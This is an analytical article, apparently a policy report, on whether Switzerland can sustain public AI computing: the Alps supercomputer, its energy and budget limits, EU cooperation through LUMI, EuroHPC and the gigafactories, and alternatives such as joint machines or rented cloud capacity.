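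At least one Swiss project has already worked this way. In January 2025, VandeVondele told visitors about a team that simulates gas and gravity in space. The team wrote its program essentially from scratch under a Swiss scheme for scientific software, now in its eighth year. It then ran the program on 16,416 of LUMI's GPUs and won 22 million GPU-hours there, the largest such allocation in Europe. Alps has a small number of the same type of AMD chips as LUMI, so Swiss scientists can prepare a program at home and run it in Finland.

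"Soon Alps will be too small for pre-training LLMs," Bianco and colleagues, including Schulthess, wrote in September 2025. Alps can still train models like Apertus. Training the larger Apertus again would take 8.8 million GPU-hours, and in May 2026 Salathé presented the planned version 2 as part of a series trained on Alps. But the machine is too small to keep up with the rest of the field as models grow. A model that needed ten times as much computation as the larger Apertus would take 88 million GPU-hours, occupying every GH200 in Alps for more than 11 months and leaving none for other scientists. Alexander Ilic, who heads ETH Zurich's AI Centre, told Swissinfo that Switzerland would probably need 20 to 100 times its present computing power within ten years.

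The European Union expects each of its planned "AI gigafactories" to hold 100,000 advanced processors, about nine times as many as Alps, and technology companies have announced sites of similar size. Alps needs 10 MW for its 10,752 GH200s, or about 0.93 kW each. At that rate, 100,000 would need 93 MW, almost exactly the limit Schulthess set for Switzerland. Newer chips do more work per watt, but manufacturers also pack far more of them together. According to the Swiss Science Council's *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* (2026), Nvidia's designs are moving towards racks that draw a megawatt each, a tenth of what Alps needs.

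LUMI, at about 20 MW, is only twice the size of Alps and would not solve the problem by itself. In their slides, Schulthess and his colleagues put "Scaling from 10s to 100s of MW" beside LUMI, which suggests that they are attracted by the site's room to grow.

### How firm the Swiss limit is

Money is a large part of why Schulthess says Switzerland cannot be autonomous. A machine that drew 100 MW all year would use 876 gigawatt-hours. At the price in Schulthess's forecast for 2025, CHF 0.23 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about CHF 200 million a year, three times CSCS's total income. Even at half that price, the bill would be well above that income.

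The physical limit seems less strict. Students at ETH Zurich describe a commercial data centre campus near Zurich with a planned capacity of 50 MW, five times that of Alps. But such sites strain local electricity supplies. *Beringen gilt jetzt als IT-Gemeinde*, an interview from the federal energy office (BFE), discusses a data centre in the village of Beringen that could need up to three quarters as much electricity as its whole canton.

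Swiss institutions told the Swiss Science Council, which advises the government, that the country could not expand its supercomputing because energy was too expensive and the grid could not supply enough. Foreign centres either had no such difficulty or were willing to pay high prices because digital sovereignty mattered politically. Schulthess's "never" is therefore partly a judgement about what Switzerland will pay for. A successor several times the size of Alps could probably be built in Switzerland if parliament funded it, though one of several hundred megawatts would be very hard to justify.

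Some of the council's interviewees proposed a division of labour similar to Schulthess's. Several countries would jointly build a very large machine where power is plentiful and use it to pre-train a common model. Each country would then refine the model at home.

### Whether a machine abroad gives the same control

The move would weaken model sovereignty least, because a trained model is a set of files that researchers can copy to Lugano and keep, whatever happens to the computer that produced them. Training data would have to comply with the host country's law, which meets Schulthess's definition only if "ruling law" need not be Swiss. Sovereignty over infrastructure and operation would weaken most, because CSCS would be one of several parties deciding what to buy and whose work comes first.

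Schulthess has already seen how a partner can use that position. In May 2021, two months after he had described LUMI to Ulmer as half of a joint infrastructure, Switzerland broke off negotiations with the EU on a framework agreement. He complained in the SonntagsZeitung interview that EuroHPC, the EU-controlled joint undertaking for public supercomputers that oversees LUMI, had been making difficulties ever since, and that Switzerland could "no longer play our full part". Swiss access has since improved, but the dispute was not about computing and CSCS could not settle it. Moving production to Finland would leave the dependence on American chips in place and add one on the EU.

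Salathé goes further. He says true sovereignty, which Swissinfo defines as control at every level of the supply chain, is "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". Schulthess would probably agree that such control is impossible, since it is close to what he calls autonomy. They disagree over whether anything less counts as sovereignty. Behind the choice of words is a practical worry about replacing computers as they wear out. If CSCS has to replace its machine every five years or so, and a foreign government can refuse the sale, CSCS controls its infrastructure only until the next purchase.

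Schulthess ended his April 2026 talk with the advice "Invest in things we can sustain". Under it he listed open-source software and models, and collaboration on data and infrastructure. The advice on open source is sound, because Switzerland can keep using Apertus and OpenCHAMI even if every foreign partner withdraws, and the people who built them will know how to build the next version. Skills also give a small country something to offer. Swiss institutions told the Swiss Science Council that they needed first-rate AI expertise to negotiate with suppliers and to make themselves indispensable to international partners. Foreign centres said CSCS had been a driving force behind LUMI.

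Collaboration on infrastructure is harder to sustain, and other proposals for it have the same problem. Swissinfo describes a British proposal for an "Airbus for AI", modelled on the aircraft maker that European states created together in the 1960s. Joint ownership spreads the cost but makes each member depend on the others' goodwill.

ECMWF, the weather centre whose archive CSCS already uses, may be a better model for Switzerland. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation, and Switzerland was one of its 18 founding members in 1975. Swiss membership does not depend on a framework agreement with the EU. A shared AI machine on the same terms would still need American chips, but Swiss researchers would be less likely to lose access because of an unrelated dispute with the EU.

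## Swiss and European decisions on public compute, 2025 to 2026

Schulthess can plan a machine and look for partners abroad, but he does not decide whether Switzerland pays for it. Every four years the Federal Council, the country's government, sends parliament a spending plan for education, research and innovation. According to the Swiss Science Council, the plan for 2025 to 2028 includes money for Alps, as did the previous two. The cantons run their own universities, most of which have computers smaller than Alps.

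### How much Switzerland spends

Swissinfo reports that the Swiss AI Initiative has CHF 20 million through 2028, and that running the initiative and the Alps supercomputer costs about CHF 10 million a year for management and energy. That running cost looks low, since CSCS spent CHF 10.3 million on energy alone in 2025. The CHF 20 million also excludes computing time, the initiative's largest subsidy. At CHF 0.32 to 0.96 per GPU-hour, its 20 million GPU-hours a year are worth CHF 6.4 to 19.2 million, more than a year's share of the CHF 20 million.

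Salathé told Swissinfo that sovereignty would require "much bigger investments". He expects public money to attract private money, as it did in Silicon Valley in the 1950s and 1960s, and complains that the government's savings package cuts research and innovation instead. Singapore has earmarked about CHF 1.3 billion for AI projects, roughly eleven times Swissinfo's combined figure for Alps and the initiative.

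Denmark has found private money for a machine of this kind. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the state's export and investment fund finance the company that owns Gefion, a supercomputer for universities, start-ups and larger firms. A foundation might pay for a Swiss machine too, but an ordinary investor would want income from customers, and CSCS is not allowed to sell a commercial service.

Ilic estimates that Switzerland will need 20 to 100 times its present computing power within ten years. If CSCS replaces its supercomputer every five years, each of the next two would have to be 4.5 to 10 times as powerful as the one before. Better chips would provide part of that increase at the same price. Ilic leads a centre that uses the CSCS supercomputer. Swiss universities told the Science Council that they find future needs hard to predict, partly because better software may reduce them.

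### Parliament overrules the Federal Council

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS develop Apertus, so the Federal Chancellery's remark that volunteers maintain open models doesn't fit it well. The Chancellery's concern about lasting costs is better founded, because the Swiss AI Initiative is funded only through 2028. The government could remove that concern itself by committing funds for longer.

Parliament has pushed the government to do more. Charles Juillard, a member of the Council of States, the chamber that represents the cantons, proposed a motion instructing the Federal Council to draft a law on "sovereign digital infrastructure". The law would allow the federal government to promote, co-finance, steer and supervise such infrastructure, together with the cantons, research institutes and companies. The infrastructure would include a cloud service and an independent exchange platform.

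According to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil national approuve le projet d'infrastructure numérique souveraine* (2026), the Council of States adopted the motion in the spring by 31 votes to 11. The National Council, the larger chamber, approved it on 25 September by 126 to 66. Its security committee had backed the motion by 13 to 12.

The committee's majority argued that the federal government's new cloud is for public authorities and will not serve companies. The minority shared the aim but thought existing law was sufficient. It warned that costs would be high and hard to predict, and that the work could take resources from projects under way. The Federal Council likewise argued that existing law already allows authorities to provide computing services to other public and private bodies, and added that parliament had already asked for a strategy on digital sovereignty.

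Swico, the Swiss digital industry association, also opposed the motion. It saw no clear need for legislation and questioned whether the federal government had the necessary powers. Swico (2026) reports that the Federal Council accepted most of a second motion by Juillard but rejected its call for measures to support cantons, companies and universities, so the government seems more willing to secure its own systems than to pay for those of others.

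The motion may do less for Alps than its title suggests. In the text published by datenrecht.ch, Juillard wants companies and operators of critical infrastructure to be able to keep their data in Switzerland, safe from cyberattacks. He does not mention supercomputers or model training. He accepts that Switzerland cannot build everything alone, but says cooperation with foreign partners must come under Swiss law or an international agreement. If lawmakers applied that condition to research, a shared machine in Finland would need to be covered by a treaty.

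The vote obliges the Federal Council to propose a law, but the motion names no sum of money. In November, the Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) at EPFL considered that Switzerland still lacked a national strategy for AI sovereignty. The programme for its conference that month, *AI Sovereignty* (2026), contrasts the federal administration's implementation plan with the strategy the organisers want for universities, companies and the cantons. They define sovereignty much as Schulthess does, as the ability to choose how to build, buy and use AI and to change provider. They call this "strategic autonomy, not independence", whereas Schulthess uses "autonomous" for the independence he considers out of reach.

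### The Swiss Science Council's three levels

The Swiss Science Council (2026) presented a plan for research computing on 12 May. It had interviewed 13 Swiss organisations, mainly universities, and four foreign supercomputing centres. It proposes one system with three levels, which researchers could enter through a single access point:

- At the top, Alps and foreign supercomputers such as LUMI would serve the most demanding work.
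- In the middle, a new national service would serve the many researchers who need more than their university has but less than a supercomputer. The Science Council suggests that an existing organisation such as Switch, the foundation that provides networks and cloud services to Swiss universities, could expand to run it.
- At the regional level, universities would keep their own computing centres and add AI experts who direct colleagues to a suitable machine.

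Sabine Süsstrunk, who chairs the Science Council and is a dean at EPFL, explains the reasoning in ICTjournal's *Sabine Süsstrunk, Conseil suisse de la science et EPFL* (2026). She distinguishes research on AI from research that uses it. Someone developing a new model may need enormous computing power, while a historian with a large archive may need only a moderate amount, plus an expert who can turn a historical question into a program. She says most researchers do not have to start on the largest machine.

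Süsstrunk complains that Switzerland's computing systems are too fragmented. Universities that build separately duplicate each other's spending when budgets are tight and computing costs are rising. Their systems are also incompatible. For example, she says a researcher who starts on a local computer at the University of Geneva and needs more power should be able to move to Alps without rebuilding the whole software environment.

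Much of this supports the way Schulthess has built Alps. He wanted scientists to move between Lugano and LUMI without noticing much difference, and Süsstrunk wants the same between Geneva and Lugano. Containers, which Alps users already have, are one way to do this. PSI has shown that an institution can give up plans for its own data centre and still configure its own system on a shared machine. The foreign centres also expect supercomputers and commercial clouds to converge, as Schulthess did when he planned Alps.

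The plan poses more of a problem for a policy that concentrates money on one flagship. A middle level would compete with Alps's successor for funds, and CSCS might not run it. In principle CSCS could set up a virtual cluster on Alps for these users, but the machine is full, and small clusters can be expensive to maintain. Running routine student exercises on some of the country's most sought-after chips would also make little sense.

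The number of researchers in each group is uncertain. The Science Council's diagram of its three levels runs from 10 to 10,000 users, but the Council says these numbers are only examples. Süsstrunk's "most" is plausible and matches what the universities said in interviews, but a count of the jobs they run would be a better basis for deciding how much to spend on each level.

### Who should control CSCS

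Some universities told the Science Council that they find it very difficult to get time on Alps through the User Lab. Interviewees also saw the Swiss AI Initiative as mainly benefiting the ETH Domain, although it presents itself as a national programme. The figures partly support this complaint. ETH Zurich and EPFL used 49% of the User Lab's time in 2025, and they also lead the initiative, whose platform had almost half of the GH200 nodes. Other universities may have fewer researchers who need such a machine, so the shares alone do not prove unfair treatment.

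The Science Council wants a new governance structure for CSCS, so that the centre does not depend on the interests of any one institution. Some of the foreign centres went further and recommended making CSCS independent of ETH Zurich and funding it directly. They also praised it as visionary and exceptionally well connected with suppliers, which suggests that the current arrangement has served Schulthess well. A separate reform within the ETH Domain could place CSCS in a new digital unit with the Swiss Data Science Center. That would weaken its tie to ETH Zurich, but cantonal universities would still apply to a centre that belongs to the ETH Domain.

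The Science Council wants a strategy board of experts above all three levels, appointed by the Federal Council and with the power to decide. It wants the board to be independent of every institution, but also wants its members to represent the users of national and regional computers. These demands are hard to reconcile because most of the people who know these machines best work for the institutions that want them.

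The Science Council sets out funding principles but no total. It says that research grants are too short-term to support computing infrastructure, and that long-term funding should cover staff and user support as well as hardware. The Chancellery also recognizes that such systems cost money for as long as they run, but treats this as a reason for caution.

### What EuroHPC offers Swiss researchers

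An AI Factory, in EuroHPC's terms, combines a public supercomputer with staff who help researchers, companies and public bodies use it for AI. An antenna provides similar help and works with one or more factories. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), there are 19 factories and 13 antennas. Switzerland joined the network in October 2025 with an antenna called HEARTS, as announced in GGBA's *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new “HEARTS” antenna* (2025).

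HEARTS runs on Alps. CSCS and its partners at ETH Zurich and EPFL are developing one service that runs finished models for users and another that adapts models to new tasks. They will test both on weather forecasting and sensitive health data, and they plan courses for hundreds of people. The antenna works closely with the LUMI AI Factory in Finland. Because Alps is already full, the antenna mainly offers users more help and a wider network, not more compute.

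Swiss relations with the EU have improved since Schulthess complained about EuroHPC in 2024. On 10 November 2025, the two sides signed an agreement that associates Switzerland with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and Digital Europe, its digital technology programme. The agreement applies retroactively from the start of 2025, according to a *Status update* (2025) from SERI, the federal research secretariat. In December, Switzerland gained full access to calls in sensitive fields, including AI, for 2026 and 2027, according to SERI's *Status update* (2025) of 12 December.

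This access costs money and is not yet permanent. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliamentary chamber approves funds for EU programmes* reports an additional CHF 58.3 million for EU research programmes in 2026, nearly three times the Swiss AI Initiative's cash budget through 2028. The foreign ministry (FDFA) says the agreement applies only provisionally until Switzerland ratifies a wider package of treaties with the EU. Access therefore still depends on a political decision about other matters, much as it did in 2021.

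### The gigafactories

On 30 July 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large sites for training and running models. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the European Commission's estimate of at least €4 to 5 billion each, so seven would cost at least €28 to 35 billion. According to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026), only about €1 billion of public money was committed when bidding opened. Most of the remaining public money is to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

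Bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline to 3 December for one of the two lots. Bidders for the other lot have until 4 February 2027, because governments needed more time to approve their budgets. EuroHPC originally expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and expected the sites to start work within 18 months, by the second half of 2028.

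Switzerland cannot host a gigafactory because the sites have to be in EU countries, but Swiss researchers might be able to use one. EuroHPC plans to open the gigafactories to users who live in its participating states, so Swiss access depends on the country's status in EuroHPC. Association with the research programmes may not be enough.

Even if Switzerland gained access to a gigafactory, it would have less control over it than it has over LUMI. Switzerland belongs to the consortium that hosts LUMI and shares its cost with EuroHPC, whereas companies will lead the gigafactories, and EuroHPC and national governments will buy computing time from them. Some of the foreign centres that spoke to the Science Council called gigafactories the model of the future, while others criticised their commercial focus and the small role for universities.

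The gigafactories would still depend on American suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for them, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The EU calls this infrastructure sovereign, which makes sense only if the word means roughly what Schulthess means by it.

### JUPITER compared with Alps

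JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany, is an example of what a larger country can do with European money. It was still among the world's ten most powerful systems in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

| | Alps | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 0.43 × 10^18 | More than 10^18 |
| Who paid for it | Mainly the Swiss federal government, through the ETH Domain | Half EuroHPC, half German federal and state ministries |
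| How scientists get time | Peer review in the User Lab; separate platforms for the Swiss AI Initiative and others | Scientific review |
| What companies may do | Joint research, if they cover their costs | Apply like universities and publish their results, or use the JUPITER AI Factory |

JUPITER is at least 2.3 times as fast as Alps on the standard test, which measures scientific calculation, not AI training. But it is still far smaller than the newest private sites. Astrid Lambrecht, who heads the Jülich research centre, is therefore too optimistic when she says in the Helmholtz Association's *Keeping up with the US and China* that the machine will let Europe train the largest AI models independently for the first time.

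JUPITER's funding model may be more useful to Switzerland than the machine's size. EuroHPC paid half the cost of the supercomputer, which is in Germany. A similar arrangement would let Switzerland keep a machine at home for less money, in exchange for sharing the computing time. It would not solve the electricity problem, and it would again tie CSCS to the EU.

### Alliances and rented compute

David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London propose a "federation of sovereign AIs", in which countries keep their own AI systems but share data, infrastructure and research. This would suit Switzerland, which already has Alps and Apertus to contribute and would keep both if the federation failed. The proposal's weakness is scale, because training a large model usually requires thousands of processors on one very fast network, and national machines in different countries are not equivalent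 to one large machine.

The "Airbus for AI" proposal could overcome that if its members paid for a single site. Joshua Tan, one of its initiators, told Swissinfo that no country can compete with the large technology companies alone. But members would first have to agree on the site, the budget and whose work comes first. Some of the Science Council's interviewees want a joint machine and suggested that governments and companies finance it together. They noted that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, already has fast data connections to its member countries. Those connections would help move data, but the joint machine would raise the same political questions, which are harder.

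The campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft also wants Switzerland to work with the EU. In *How Switzerland can move towards an independent digital future*, Sommer calls an entirely Swiss system unrealistic and argues for open-source software that Swiss firms can adapt. He is mainly concerned with office software and cloud storage. In late 2024, the government paid about CHF 150 million for Microsoft licences without a public tender. His argument for shared software is stronger than his argument for a shared cloud, because a country can copy open code and keep it if an alliance breaks up.

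Renting from a hyperscaler would be quicker than any of these. A university could use the newest chips for a few months without finding a site, a power supply or a team of engineers. Contracts could fix the price, keep data in Switzerland, let the university hold the encryption keys and guarantee that it could take its data with it if it left.

Cost is the main objection to using hyperscalers' clouds. Many Swiss institutions told the Science Council that they could not afford them for regular use, although some rent capacity for short peaks. Renting makes economic sense for occasional work because an owner pays for a machine even when it is idle, but a machine as busy as Alps is worth owning.

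Contracts also have legal limits, because a provider cannot promise a Swiss customer that it will disobey its own government. Sommer points out that the US Cloud Act gives American authorities access to data held by American providers, even in data centres in Switzerland. C4DT adds that US export controls restricted foreigners' access to leading American AI models in the first half of 2026.

How much this matters depends on the work. A model like Apertus learns mostly from public text, and its developers publish the model, so there is little to keep secret. If a provider cut them off, they could continue elsewhere from the last saved copy. Renting is therefore easier to defend for pre-training than for patient records or the daily weather forecast, where a leak or an interruption would do immediate harm.

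### What could replace Alps

The next large public funding decision is the spending plan for 2029 to 2032. The Science Council leaves open whether Switzerland should keep funding Alps and the Swiss AI Initiative in that period or whether another solution would offer better value. Its Swiss interviewees did not expect a larger supercomputer in Switzerland and saw two alternatives: working with hyperscalers at higher cost or investing in machines abroad. The Science Council recommends investing in machines abroad and linking them with Swiss ones.

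CSCS's present budget would not pay for much growth at home. At the 2024 rate of CHF 20 million a year, it could invest CHF 80 million over four years. Schulthess estimates that a machine like Alps would have cost CHF 400 million at later prices, so CHF 80 million would have bought a fifth of one. His figure may be too high, and computing power should become cheaper by 2029. But even Ilic's lower estimate implies a successor 4.5 times as powerful as Alps, which this budget is unlikely to cover.

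Alps could also be passed on to researchers with more modest needs, as some interviewees suggested for older supercomputers. This would give the proposed middle level a machine without a new purchase. Alps would still use about CHF 10 million of electricity a year at 2025 prices, and its spare parts and software updates would come from American manufacturers.
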